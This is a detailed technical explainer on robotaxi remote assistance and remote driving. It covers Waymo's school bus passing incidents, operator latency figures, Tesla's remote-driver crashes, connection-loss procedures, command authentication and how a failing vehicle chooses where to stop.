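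Waymo had already recalled its software for a different fault involving school buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company explained that some cars had stopped for a bus but then moved off while its signals were still on, because the software had calculated that they might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. The fault appeared after an August 2025 update changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. Waymo knew of 12 citations connected with it. By 17 November, all 3,067 affected vehicles had new software that no longer prioritised getting out of the way.

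The recall report describes changes to the ADS but none to remote assistance. On Oltorf Street, however, the car stopped and moved off only after an agent answered a question it had sent. NHTSA had already told Waymo, in a letter of 3 December, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), to describe the role of remote assistance around school buses and the criteria by which the ADS or an agent decides that a car may pass one. It also asked how Waymo designs changes to the agents' interface.

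### Possible reasons for the "No"

Markey's office asks whether the agent held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had given the agent outdated information. Neither explanation fits the known facts well.

The office's concern about licences applies mainly to Waymo's overseas agents, who need only a local licence. This agent was in Michigan. Waymo requires all its agents to hold a driving licence, but the NTSB does not mention this agent's. In any case, the question was whether some lights were on, and answering it did not require knowledge of the Texas traffic code.

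The connection between Waymo's cars and its agents typically has a delay of a fraction of a second. A delay that short would not have hidden the stop arms from the agent, because the bus and the car were both standing still and the arms were still out when the car passed. A frozen picture, or one many seconds old, might have hidden them, and Waymo's logs should show whether the agent had one.

The agent may have had a worse view than the clear weather suggests. Three cars drove between the Waymo car and the bus, and each could have briefly hidden the stop arms. Strobing lights are dark for part of each cycle, so a quick glance could miss them. The agent may also have taken the passing traffic as a sign that the bus had finished loading. That would be weak evidence in Austin, where human drivers have committed more than 10,000 school bus violations in a year, according to a figure Waymo cites.

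All of this is conjecture until the investigators report what was on the agent's screen and for how long, whether the agent rewound the video, how the ADS had classified the lights, and which answers the agent could choose from.

### Waymo's response and the later investigations

When the NTSB opened its investigation in January, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said there had been no collisions and that Waymo was confident its safety performance around school buses was "superior to human drivers". CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* also reports that Waymo refused the Austin school district's request to stop operating while school buses were running. Peña made his statement before the NTSB published the agent's answer, and he did not mention remote assistance in it.

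By contrast, Koopman's rough calculation in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* suggests that Waymo is perhaps ten times worse than human drivers at obeying school bus laws. Settling the question would require knowing how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars and human drivers each encounter. In its December letter, NHTSA asked Waymo for the number its cars encounter.

The NTSB later added another Austin case, from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. CBS News reported that the whole investigation would likely take 12 to 14 months, which would put the final report in early 2027. Koopman said it could take up to 24 months.

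On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a separate inquiry into whether the recall had worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo had installed the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but a citation requires someone to record the violation. Koopman points out that Austin's buses carry enforcement cameras, while the Atlanta reports depended on people who happened to be watching.

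### Can the ADS reject bad advice?

All seven developers told Markey's office that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but their wording varies. Waymo said that its ADS "can" reject a suggestion if the system determines that this is appropriate. Zoox said its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk", which is closer to a guarantee. A single case of a vehicle acting on such guidance would disprove Zoox's statement but not Waymo's, which only describes an ability.

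The assurance is reasonable when the ADS can detect the hazard itself. If an agent draws a path through a parked van, the sensors detect the van and the ADS can reject the path. The ADS can also override outdated advice. If an agent clears the vehicle to move and a cyclist then rides in front of it, the ADS can brake without human input.

It is much weaker when the ADS requests help because it cannot resolve a question itself. If the software cannot determine whether a bus's signals are active, it could reject the agent's "No" only by relying on an assessment it had already found insufficient. The agent's answer therefore decides the matter, even though the ADS still controls the steering and brakes.

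The ADS can still detect people and obstacles after a wrong answer. Waymo said in its recall report that the sensors for avoiding people and collisions had stayed fully functional as its cars passed buses. But the law on school buses also requires traffic to wait even when the road looks empty, because a child may step out from in front of the bus too late for any vehicle to stop.

Some questions fall between these cases. For example, the ADS might estimate a 70% chance that the signals are active. A "No" would then conflict with the vehicle's own evidence, and the software could require a second opinion before the vehicle moves. The NTSB has not reported what estimate, if any, the Waymo car had.

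In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman writes that a Waymo car arguably drops to SAE Level 2, where a human driver supervises the automation throughout, for a few tens of seconds while it asks for help. The comparison rightly draws attention to the agent's influence, but the label does not fit well because Waymo's agents cannot brake, as a Level 2 driver can, and may see the scene only briefly. Calling them drivers would give them responsibility without the means to exercise it.

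### Designing the question

The prompt in Austin combined the questions of whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. "No" could mean that it was some other kind of bus, that it was a school bus with its signals off, or that the agent had not noticed any signals. A better prompt would be the single question "Are any red lights flashing or stop arms extended on this bus?", with the possible answers "yes", "no, I can see that they are off" and "cannot tell".

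The screen should also state what the car will do next, for example, "If you answer no, the car will pass the bus." Without that line, the agent may think they are only labelling a picture and not know that their answer affects what the car does.

Passing a bus whose signals are on is a much worse mistake than waiting for one whose signals are off. Let *H* be the harm from the first mistake, *D* the harm from the second, and *p* the chance that the signals are on. Driving on is the better choice only when *pH* is less than (1 − *p*)*D*, which means that *p* must be below *D*/(*D* + *H*). If the first mistake is 1,000 times as harmful as the second, *p* must be below about 0.1%. The figure of 1,000 is only an illustration, but with any plausible ratio, the car should need much stronger evidence to move than to stay.

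### Four remedies and the time they take

The delays in this table are rough estimates that a centre should replace with its own measurements.

| Change | What it could prevent | Added delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play the last 10 seconds of video before the agent can answer | Missing a light between flashes, or a stop arm behind a passing car | Up to 10 seconds | The agent may still misread the scene |
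| Offer "cannot tell" as an answer | A guess that reaches the ADS as a firm "No" | None if the agent is sure | Agents may avoid it, or use it too freely |
| Require a second agent to confirm a release | One person's slip | 10 to 30 seconds, more at busy times | Both agents may have the same poor view |
| Keep the car waiting until the ADS detects that the signals are off | A release on an agent's word alone | Usually until the bus leaves | A faulty signal could hold the car indefinitely |

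Waymo's agents can already rewind the video, so the first change would only make that step automatic. A ten-second delay does little harm when the car is stopped behind or opposite a bus, but it is a long delay when the car is blocking an ambulance.

Adding a "cannot tell" answer is the cheapest change, but it will work only if the centre doesn't penalise agents for choosing it. Scoring agents on how fast they answer could also push them towards a quick "No". A "cannot tell" answer should keep the car where it is and automatically send the case to a senior agent.

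A second agent helps less than it would if the two agents' mistakes were independent, because a passing truck that hides the stop arm from one agent also hides it from the other. If their mistakes were independent and each agent missed active signals once in 100 cases, both would miss them once in 10,000. The second agent should see the full video and answer without knowing what the first one chose.

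Making the car wait by default would have prevented the Austin violation most directly, because the agent's "No" would not have released the car. This default suits school buses well, since the car is legally required to wait and the bus will normally leave soon. It needs a time limit, after which a senior agent checks for a broken signal. It would be a poor default for a vehicle stopped on a railway crossing, so a centre has to set the default for each type of question.

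For school buses, an operator could make cars wait by default, let agents answer "cannot tell", and bring in a second agent only when someone proposes to release the car. Most requests would then take no extra staff time. Koopman suggests acting before a car needs to ask, by using the online apps that track school buses to keep cars away from the buses.

Operators would also have to count the right events to know whether any of this helped. Rudin and colleagues propose ten measures for operations centres, including the number of collisions involving remote assistance. That count would miss the Austin case, which involved no collision. A centre should also record every answer that led to a traffic violation, and review a sample of the answers that seemed to cause no trouble.

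## Driving a vehicle remotely, and coping with delay and lost connections

When advice doesn't get a vehicle moving, most companies send a crew. A few let a remote driver control the steering, accelerator and brakes over a mobile network. The remote driver sees the road after a slight delay, and each command takes more time to reach the vehicle. If the network fails, the vehicle has to stop on its own.

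### The control loop

If a child steps off the kerb while a remote driver is easing a taxi out of a dead-end street, seven things have to happen before the taxi slows down.

1. **Camera.** A camera that takes 30 images a second produces one every 33 milliseconds (ms), so the child's first step may wait that long to appear in an image.
2. **Encoding.** Uncompressed video at that rate and a modest resolution of 1280 by 720 pixels amounts to about 660 megabits a second, too much for a car to upload reliably. A computer in the car compresses it, which takes time.
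3. **Network.** The video travels by radio to a mast and then by cable to the operations centre. When many phones are using the same mast, some of the data has to wait.
4. **Display.** The remote driver's workstation decompresses the images and puts them on the screen.
5. **Human reaction.** The driver notices the child, decides to brake and moves a foot.
6. **Command.** The workstation sends the pedal position back through the network. This message is tiny compared with the video.
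7. **Actuator.** The car's brakes build up pressure and the car begins to slow.

The driver sees the car slow down only after the next images have passed through the first four steps. Steering feedback is delayed in the same way, so a driver who turns the wheel and sees nothing happen may turn it further, then have to correct both movements when the car responds.

*Latency* is the delay in all or part of this loop. One-way latency covers a single direction, such as from the car to the centre, while round-trip latency covers both. A figure for the network alone leaves out the delays added by the camera, the screen and the brakes. *Motion-to-Motion Latency Measurement Framework for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2025) proposes timing the system from one physical movement to another, which is closer to the delay a remote driver experiences.

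*Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) lists limited awareness of the surroundings and insufficient feedback as handicaps alongside delay. For example, a remote driver may not know that a tyre has touched the kerb until the camera picture tilts, whereas a driver in the seat can feel it.

### Tesla's last resort

Tesla told Senator Markey in March 2026 that its remote staff may take direct control of a car in rare cases. Its letter called this the "final escalation manoeuvre", for use once everything else has failed, according to NDTV's *Tesla Admits Remote Human Operators Control Its Self-Driving Cars*. TechSpot reports that remote staff can take over only at 2 mph or less. If the automated driving system grants them direct access, they can drive at up to 10 mph.

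The limits make sense for moving a stuck car a short distance. A car travelling at 10 mph has about a twelfth of the energy it has at 35 mph, so a collision should do much less damage. The takeover limit also means that nobody has to take control of a car in fast traffic while still working out what is around it.

Tesla has reported five crashes to NHTSA in which a remote employee was driving. The details below come from Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) and, for the two August crashes, UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*.

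| Date and city | Speed | What the car hit | Situation beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | 8 mph | A metal fence, after mounting the kerb | The ADS would not move forward, and the steward asked for help |
| January 2026, Austin | 9 mph | A construction barricade | The steward asked for help with navigation |
| May 2026, Houston | 2 mph | A hidden tree stump on a grassy slope | The car had stopped on a dead-end street |
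| August 2026, Dallas | 0.4 mph | A parked SUV | The car had stopped between the SUV and a concrete mixer |
| August 2026, Austin | 1 mph | A dumpster | The car was in an alley between the dumpster and a utility pole |

None of the five carried a passenger. *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes* reports that the steward in the July 2025 crash had minor injuries, and places the stewards in the passenger seat in both early crashes. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* places them behind the wheel, the only seat from which a person could have steered away from the fence.

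Delay cannot explain much of the three slowest crashes. At 0.4 mph, even a half-second delay would put the car only about 9 cm ahead of where the screen showed it. The driver more likely misjudged the gap or could not see the corner of the car. In Houston, the stump was hidden. Better views of the car's corners and a distance reading on the screen might have helped more than a faster network.

Remote interventions that go well do not produce crash reports, so Electrek's observation that every intervention in a crash report ended in a collision would be true of any company. Tesla does not disclose how often its staff take over, so nobody outside the company can tell whether five crashes came from 50 takeovers or 50,000. The reports show that remote drivers hit stationary objects at very low speeds, and that a speed cap reduces the damage but does not prevent the collision.

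The crashes are also hard to find in the data. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, notes that in two of the five reports Tesla did not enter a remote operator in the field for driver type. An inspector who filters the database by that field will miss those two crashes. Their reports mention remote staff only in the written accounts, which Tesla kept confidential until May 2026. Tesla also marked its driving system as "verified engaged" in all five reports.

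### What other companies allow

Motorhead found no account of a remote driver at the controls in more than 2,700 crash reports that Waymo and Zoox have filed since 2021. That fits both companies' statements that their agents only advise.

Waymo described one exception in its letter to Markey. A specially trained member of its Event Response Team can prompt a stuck car to move forward at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, to get it out of a traffic lane. According to Electrek, Waymo says nobody has used the function outside training. It would suit a car blocking an ambulance on a straight road, but the fixed steering angles would make it awkward to use in an alley like the one in Austin.

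Evidence about Chinese operators is older and is not a good guide to what their staff do today. In 2020, Baidu, which runs the Apollo Go robotaxi service, presented a 5G remote driving service that would let a person take control of a car in an exceptional emergency. Pony.ai's 2021 plan for California, by contrast, was for remote staff to guide its cars.

Other firms base their whole service on remote driving. Brettin and colleagues cite Vay, based in Berlin, and Elmo, whose staff drive from a station with a steering wheel and pedals. A car driven this way need not have an ADS, and without one a lost connection is harder to handle.

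### The delays that companies reported

Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven US developers for their average and worst-case latency. The table lists the answers his office published.

| Company | Typical or average delay | Worst case | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, US agents | 150 ms | None published | One-way |
| Waymo, overseas agents | 250 ms | None published | One-way |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms | One-way for the typical figure; not specified for the worst case |
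| Nuro | 200 ms | None published | One-way |
| Motional | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | None published | One-way, each direction separately |
| Zoox | None published | 333 ms | Not specified |
| Tesla | None given | None given | – |
| Aurora | None given | None given | – |

All of these delays except Tesla's are for staff who give advice. The only company in the table known to have driven its robotaxis remotely on public roads gave no figure.

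Motional's answer is the most useful because it separates the two directions. Video takes 300 ms to reach the agent and a reply takes 80 ms to reach the car, a plausible difference given how much more data the video contains. Doubling a one-way figure to estimate the round trip could therefore give a result that is far too high or too low. For Motional, doubling the video delay would give 600 ms, but the two delays add up to 380 ms.

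Markey's office argues that Waymo's overseas figure undermines the company's claim that distance matters less than network infrastructure. The office is partly right. Light in optical fibre travels about 200,000 km a second, and Manila is roughly 11,000 km from San Francisco, so a signal takes at least 55 ms to travel between them. That would account for over half of the 100 ms difference. The rest could come from longer cable routes or equipment along the way, which Waymo could improve.

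### From milliseconds to metres

A delay becomes a distance once the car is moving. If *v* is the speed, *L* the transmission delay, *R* the driver's reaction time and *a* the braking deceleration, the car needs a distance of

*d* = *v*(*L* + *R*) + *v*² / 2*a*

to stop. The example below uses Motional's 380 ms for *L*, although Motional's agents do not drive. It assumes a reaction time of one second and braking at 6 metres per second squared, which is firm braking on a dry road. It leaves out any further delay in the screen and the brakes.

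| Speed | Travelled during transmission | Travelled during reaction | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mph | 0.3 m | 0.9 m | 0.1 m | 1.3 m |
| 10 mph | 1.7 m | 4.5 m | 1.7 m | 7.8 m |
| 35 mph | 5.9 m | 15.6 m | 20.4 m | 42 m |
| 65 mph | 11 m | 29 m | 70 m | 110 m |

Before braking starts, the car travels about 6 m at 10 mph and about 22 m at 35 mph. A driver in the seat also needs time to react, so only the distance in the transmission column is due to the network. At 35 mph that distance is 5.9 m, which is longer than most cars and enough to turn a near miss with a pedestrian into a collision. At 10 mph it is less than two metres, which is still too much when the car is moving slowly alongside a wall.

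An operator can use the same formula to set a speed limit. If the remote driver can rely on 10 m of clear road ahead and the transmission delay is 380 ms, the car can travel at about 12 mph and still stop in time. With a delay of one second, the limit falls to 9.5 mph, and with two seconds, to 7 mph. A fixed cap of 10 mph would be too high at either of these delays, so the software should lower the limit as the delay grows.

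### Advising a stationary vehicle

The same 380 ms delay does far less harm when an agent advises a parked car, because the car doesn't move while it waits and the ADS still controls the brakes when the car moves off.

However, people around the car may have moved by the time the answer arrives. A cyclist riding at 18 km/h covers 1.9 m in 380 ms. If the agent spends five seconds studying the scene, the cyclist covers 25 m, so the agent's thinking time matters much more than the network delay.

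Markey's office suggests that May Mobility's worst-case latency of 500 ms may be too slow for useful guidance in a dangerous situation, though it acknowledges that neither research nor a federal standard has established how much latency makes remote assistance dangerous. The concern is fair if a moving car needs an answer at once. But a person would need at least a second to respond even over a perfect connection, so depending on remote answers to avoid an imminent crash is a bigger problem than latency.

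### Evidence on how delay affects driving

For remote driving, Markey's office gives 300 ms as a delay that can be dangerous, citing a 2019 conference paper by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues. The danger depends on speed, since a car travels 4.7 m in 300 ms at 35 mph but only 27 cm at 2 mph. It also matters whether the 300 ms is a one-way or round-trip delay. Waymo's overseas latency is below 300 ms in one direction but would be above it over a round trip, unless replies travelled much faster than video.

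Variation in the delay may matter as much as its length. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* cites earlier experiments in which remote driving worked better with small, stable delays than with highly variable ones, and in which variation on a 4G network could make performance worse. The paper compares cellular networks with ITS-G5, a short-range radio system that connects vehicles to roadside equipment and should give more predictable delays. However, every street where remote driving might be necessary would need that equipment.

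A driver can get used to a steady delay by turning the wheel slightly early. If the delay jumps between 100 and 400 ms, a car moving at 10 mph may be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.8 m ahead of its position in the picture, and the driver cannot tell how far. The workstation can make the delay steady by holding each image until it is 400 ms old, but the driver then always has the longest delay. A system with May Mobility's figures would have to show every image with a delay about four times as long as usual to allow for its worst case.

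The average delay doesn't show how often these late images occur. At 30 images a second, if one image in 100 arrives late, the driver gets a late one about every three seconds. An operator should therefore record the delay that 99% or 99.9% of images stay below, separately for each area and time of day.

*Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) examines how delay affects control based on camera images, and notes that most research on delay concerns human drivers or vehicles that steer by their calculated position. Results from a software controller may help engineers find the delay at which a system becomes unstable, but they can't establish a safe limit for human operators, who anticipate, get tired and differ in skill.

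### When the connection fails among the cones

In May 2026, Brettin and his colleagues argued that an operator should allow remote driving only where the vehicle can still stop safely without a connection. Three of the four researchers work at the Technical University of Braunschweig, and the fourth works for Vay.

The main example is a construction site that the automated driving system (ADS) cannot handle. The ADS calls a remote operator, who drives the car through and hands control back at the far end. If the connection fails halfway through, the operator can no longer control the car, and the ADS is outside its operational design domain. The ADS may stop the car safely, but nobody has shown that it can. The car might brake hard in front of another vehicle or roll towards the workers.

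An ADS can back up a remote driver inside its domain, but there it could probably have driven the stretch itself. Outside that domain, a remote driver is useful but has no dependable backup. The common claim that remote driving can take over wherever an ADS reaches its limits doesn't account for this lack of backup.

A better network would fail less often but would not remove the dilemma. A car can carry several modems and use several networks, but its manufacturer does not control the masts or how many other people are using them. Brettin and colleagues consider it practically impossible to guarantee 100% reliability. They would give the vehicle a system dedicated to bringing it to a minimal risk condition, and would allow remote driving and remote assistance only in conditions where that system works.

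In one example, the ADS can drive on a fast road in dry weather, and the remote driver can continue in rain because the stopping system also works in rain. Neither the ADS nor the stopping system can handle snow, so an authority might allow the service in summer but not in winter. The connection would still affect how often trips finished, but safety would no longer depend on it.

The argument is convincing for fast roads. Its weakness is that the stopping system has to perceive the surroundings and choose a path in the same conditions that the ADS could not handle. The paper accepts that such a system would itself count as SAE Level 4, since no person is available to take over. The system may be easier to build than a full ADS because stopping is a smaller task than finishing the trip, but the proposed system has not been built or tested. A company that had a good stopping system would probably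 also have an ADS that needed less remote driving.

At very low speeds the requirement is easier to meet. A car at 5 mph can brake to a halt in under half a metre, and a vehicle behind it in a construction zone is probably moving slowly too. Simple braking might then be acceptable, provided the car is not on a railway crossing or in the path of an ambulance. An operator would have to show that it is acceptable in each type of place. Brettin and his colleagues do not make an exception for low speeds, though they suggest that leaving the permitted conditions might be justified to rescue someone from imminent danger.

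### Other ways to prepare for a lost connection

The simplest response to a lost connection is to brake in a straight line, but in the earlier simulation by Brettin and others, a rear-end collision was likely even when the car braked no harder than a human driver would. According to BSI Flex 1886, a British guide to remotely operated vehicles, a straight-line stop is unlikely to be low-risk in many situations. The guide calls for vehicles to have enough self-driving ability to stop safely when the link fails.

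Handing the car to an ordinary lane-keeping or cruise control system would not solve the problem. These Level 2 systems are designed to have a person supervising them, and the remote driver cannot do that once the connection has failed.

Other researchers have proposed keeping a *free corridor*, a stretch of clear road ahead in which the car can always stop. If the car waits half a second before treating the connection as lost and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it needs about 4 m of clear road at 10 mph and 28 m at 35 mph. The corridor protects people in front of the car but not the vehicle behind it.

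An operator can also avoid weak coverage. Neumeier and Facchi suggest planning routes only through areas with sufficient network performance and adjusting speed to connection quality. Ole Hans of Vay and others add new areas one at a time, after checking speed limits, predicting connection failures and testing the remote drivers there. Both methods make failures rarer but don't eliminate them, so they work best alongside an on-board system that can stop the vehicle.

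### A procedure for a failing connection

The vehicle should monitor the connection itself, because a warning from the operations centre may never arrive. It also needs to check video and commands separately. If the video freezes but commands still get through, the remote driver may steer by an outdated image. A timer in the corner of the screen showing the age of the newest image makes a freeze easier to notice.

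The limits in this table are illustrations for driving at up to 10 mph. An operator would have to set its own by testing.

| Connection | What the remote driver does | What the vehicle does |
|---|---|---|
| Normal: images less than 300 ms old | Drives within the permitted area | Enforces the speed limit |
| Degrading: images 300 to 500 ms old, or the delay varies widely | Slows down and looks for a place to stop | Lowers the speed limit and warns the driver |
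| Lost: no valid command or no fresh image for 500 ms | Stops giving commands and alerts the incident manager | Discards the last command and stops using its on-board system |
| Restored | Checks the surroundings and requests control again | Stays where it is until someone completes a new handover |

If the connection fails, the vehicle must discard the last command because it may have been to accelerate. When the connection returns, the vehicle should not automatically give control back to the remote driver, who may still have a foot on the pedal from before the failure. Where the vehicle stops depends on the road, and the operator should decide this before anyone starts to drive.

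Before taking control, the remote driver should confirm that the car is stationary, that the delay is acceptable in both directions and that the on-board stopping system works at that location. If a steward is aboard, the remote driver should announce the takeover, because the steward may otherwise assume that a sudden turn towards a fence is planned. The steward's order to stop should override any command from the centre.

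Staff should practise with simulated failures, including one in the middle of a turn. The log should record the age of each image when the driver saw it and the time each command reached the car, because an investigator needs both to tell whether the driver or the network was slow.

### Protecting the vehicle from forged commands

A car that accepts steering commands through a network could also accept them from an attacker. Markey asked about cybersecurity standards, but his office's published findings do not compare the companies' protections. The measures below are standard engineering practice and do not describe any one company's system.

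Encryption stops outsiders from reading the messages. To stop them from sending commands, the car also needs *authentication*, a way to check who sent a message and whether anyone has changed it. The workstation uses a secret key to calculate a short code from each command and sends the code with the command. The car checks the code and rejects the command if it does not match. Each car should have its own keys, so that an attacker who extracts them from one car cannot command the whole fleet.

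A valid command can be dangerous if it arrives at the wrong time. An attacker might record a genuine order to move forward and send it again an hour later, when a pedestrian is in front of the car. Each command therefore needs a number that the car will accept only once, and a time limit of a fraction of a second. The time limit also protects against genuine commands that are delayed in the network.

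Authentication does not stop an employee from misusing a real workstation, or an intruder from using a stolen employee login. Tesla's software assigns each connection, so staff cannot choose a car. The ADS must also grant access before they can drive, and their speed is capped at 10 mph. The car itself should enforce the access requirement and the speed cap. If the cap exists only in the workstation's software, anyone who takes over the workstation can remove it.

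Orders to stop need the same protection, even though stopping seems cautious. A forged order could halt hundreds of cars in traffic at once. An operator can require a second person to approve any order that covers more than a few vehicles, while still letting one person stop a single car immediately.

No code can prevent an attacker from jamming the radio signal. The car cannot easily distinguish jamming from poor coverage and doesn't need to, since its on-board system stops it in either case. But if several cars in one area lose their connections together, the centre should consider an attack as well as a network fault, and keep the rest of the fleet away from that area until it knows the cause.

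## Choosing where and how a vehicle should stop

Stopping at once keeps a faulty vehicle from going any further, but may leave it in the path of traffic. Driving on to a better stopping place clears the lane, if the vehicle can still drive safely that far.

### Six ways to end a trip

The options below run from a vehicle that can still do almost everything to one that can only brake.

| Option | What the vehicle must still be able to do | Hazard it removes | Hazard it creates |
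|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the trip | Drive normally, with a fault that does not affect driving | An unnecessary stop in traffic | The fault may be worse than it looks |
| Return to a depot | Drive safely within tighter limits, such as a lower speed | New trips in a faulty vehicle | Several miles of driving with one backup fewer |
| Pull over at a chosen place | Detect traffic, change lanes and find a free space | A stationary vehicle in the lane | Lane changes with a fault; a blocked cycle lane or ramp |
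| Stop on the shoulder | Steer and brake for a few seconds, and detect what is beside it | Most of the risk of a crash from behind | Fast traffic passing close to anyone who gets out |
| Stop in the lane | Stay in the lane and slow down gradually | Further movement by a vehicle that cannot steer reliably | A crash from behind; a blocked road, perhaps with an ambulance waiting |
| Brake hard | Brake | A collision with something directly ahead | A crash from behind; injuries to unbelted riders |

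Cruise, whose robotaxis left service after the crash described below, used a similar order. Its filing with the California Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024) lists five "degraded states", DS1 to DS5. A DS1 car has a harmless fault and finishes its shift. At DS2 it completes its trip under stricter limits and goes back for repair. At DS3 it pulls over. At DS4 the main driving system has partly failed, so a secondary system slows the car gradually and steers it out of places such as intersections. At DS5 the main system has failed completely and the car stops quickly in its lane. A crew has to collect any car at DS3 or higher.

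Ranking faults this way makes sense because faults limit which manoeuvres a vehicle can carry out, but the ranking doesn't determine which of the remaining manoeuvres it should choose. A car with no faults should still brake hard if a child runs out in front of it, and a DS2 car should pull over if its rider is ill.

Hard braking deserves particular caution. Rear-end collisions made up 58% of the autonomous vehicle crashes that companies reported to California between 2018 and 2022, according to a study cited in the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). That figure does not show how often the vehicle in front braked without good reason, since a driver who follows too closely can hit a car that brakes correctly. However, NHTSA investigated complaints that Cruise vehicles braked hard inappropriately, and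 closed the case in August 2024 after a software recall.

California now requires companies testing vehicles to report hard braking on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph. An event counts if the vehicle slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) and brakes at over 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. The speed-limit threshold excludes 25 mph city streets, where robotaxis do much of their driving.

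### How the ADS chooses

Developers keep most of their decision rules confidential, and the published copy of the Cruise investigation has long passages blacked out. In outline, the ADS has to do four things:

1. **Check what still works.** The vehicle monitors its sensors, computers, steering and brakes throughout the trip. The result rules out some of the options in the table.
2. **Judge the urgency.** A failed camera may leave minutes to find a space, while smoke in the cabin leaves seconds.
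3. **Find places to stop.** The ADS combines its map with what its sensors detect, because a kerb that is free on the map may have a truck parked beside it.
4. **Start the manoeuvre and keep checking.** If the fault gets worse on the way to the kerb, the vehicle has to switch to a simpler stop.

An operations centre can sometimes start this process. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* lists possible reactions when a vehicle meets conditions it cannot handle, such as snow or a construction zone. In one, a remote assistant decides that the vehicle should stop and asks the automated driving system (ADS) to reach a minimal risk condition, leaving the ADS to determine how.

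The same article requires a company to describe what the ADS can do if the connection fails, and which staff are responsible for what once a vehicle has stopped. It does not prescribe a particular stop for each fault, so two companies could comply with very different manoeuvres. An inspector has to judge whether each manoeuvre suits the roads where it would be used.

### Minimal risk condition and failure mitigation

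A *failure mitigation strategy* applies when the automated driving system (ADS) has failed so badly that it can no longer bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. According to the California State Assembly, California's rules of 28 April 2026 require manufacturers to describe both the minimal risk condition and the failure mitigation strategy. If the vehicle has no driver, the strategy must still bring it to a controlled stop.

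Reaching a minimal risk condition and failure mitigation differ in what controls the vehicle, though they may look identical from the pavement. If a car loses one laser sensor on a busy street, its ADS can use the remaining sensors to check the traffic behind, find that there is no space at the kerb and stop gently in the lane. The result can be a minimal risk condition, since SAE's definition does not require the vehicle to leave the lane. If the car instead loses all its driving computers, a simple controller attached to the brakes might stop it in the same spot with no information about what is behind, which is failure mitigation. Brettin and colleagues likewise hold that a manoeuvre made without analysing the surroundings is not a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if it ends well.

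A crash in October 2021 shows why a vehicle needs both. According to the California State Assembly, a diagnostic check on a Pony.ai test vehicle misread a tiny rounding difference as an error in the vehicle's location, and the ADS shut down. The vehicle hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds. The company corrected the code, but that fixes only one fault, and a backup controller is useful for shutdowns that nobody has foreseen. In one possible design, the ADS keeps sending the controller a short path. If the messages stop, the controller steers along the last path it received and brakes.

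Under the California DMV article, the controlled stop after an ADS failure should take the vehicle a safe distance out of the active lanes where practicable. "Where practicable" leaves room for an in-lane stop when the vehicle cannot get out of those lanes. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* says some provisions took effect immediately and others will follow in stages.

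The reports that companies must now file will show only some of these failures. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that companies report a system failure only when a test driver takes over, and a *vehicle immobilization* when a driverless vehicle stops in an active lane and someone has to drive or retrieve it. Under these definitions, a driverless car that has a serious failure but reaches the shoulder appears in neither count. An operator should record those cases itself, because they show how often a failing vehicle manages to stop out of traffic.

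### Driving 200 metres or stopping now

Suppose a driverless taxi develops a fault on a 25 mph street that carries 600 vehicles an hour in the taxi's direction, or one every six seconds. The nearest free kerb space is 200 m ahead. If the taxi stops in the lane, a crew will take 20 minutes to reach it.

| Choice | Time in the lane | Vehicles that arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Drive to the kerb at 25 mph | 18 seconds | 3 |
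| Drive to the kerb at 10 mph | 45 seconds | 7 or 8 |
| Stop in the lane until an agent solves the problem | 1 minute | 10 |
| Stop in the lane until a crew arrives | 20 minutes | 200 |
| The same, at night with 60 vehicles an hour | 20 minutes | 20 |

A delay of twenty minutes is realistic. San Francisco city officials wrote in January 2023 that unplanned stops in travel lanes had lasted from minutes to hours.

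The 200 vehicles are not 200 crashes. Nearly all the drivers will see the taxi and go round it, and the risk falls once a queue has formed and slowed everyone down. Let *c* be the chance that an arriving vehicle hits the stationary taxi, *n* the number of vehicles that arrive, and *m* the chance that the drive to the kerb causes a crash. If the crashes would be equally serious and the parked taxi is then out of danger, driving on is the better choice when

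*m* < *nc*.

If we assume *c* is one in 100,000, *nc* is 200 in 100,000, or one in 500. A taxi with a broken door sensor can surely drive 200 m with less risk than that. At night, with 20 arrivals, the limit is one in 5,000, so driving on is justified only if the taxi is in better condition.

Suppose the main brakes have failed and a backup can slow the taxi at only 2 metres per second squared. Braking from 25 mph then takes about 31 m, compared with 10 m for firm braking at 6 metres per second squared. While driving to the kerb, the taxi could not stop for anyone who stepped out less than 31 m ahead. The same 200 vehicles will arrive, but *m* has probably risen above one in 500. The taxi should brake at once and, if it can do so safely, steer towards the edge of the road as it slows.

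The case for stopping in place is even clearer when a person is under the vehicle. Even if the taxi is in perfect working order, moving it would almost certainly cause serious injury, and no precaution could make that safe. It must stay where it is with the parking brake on, and hazard lights and other drivers can reduce the danger from traffic.

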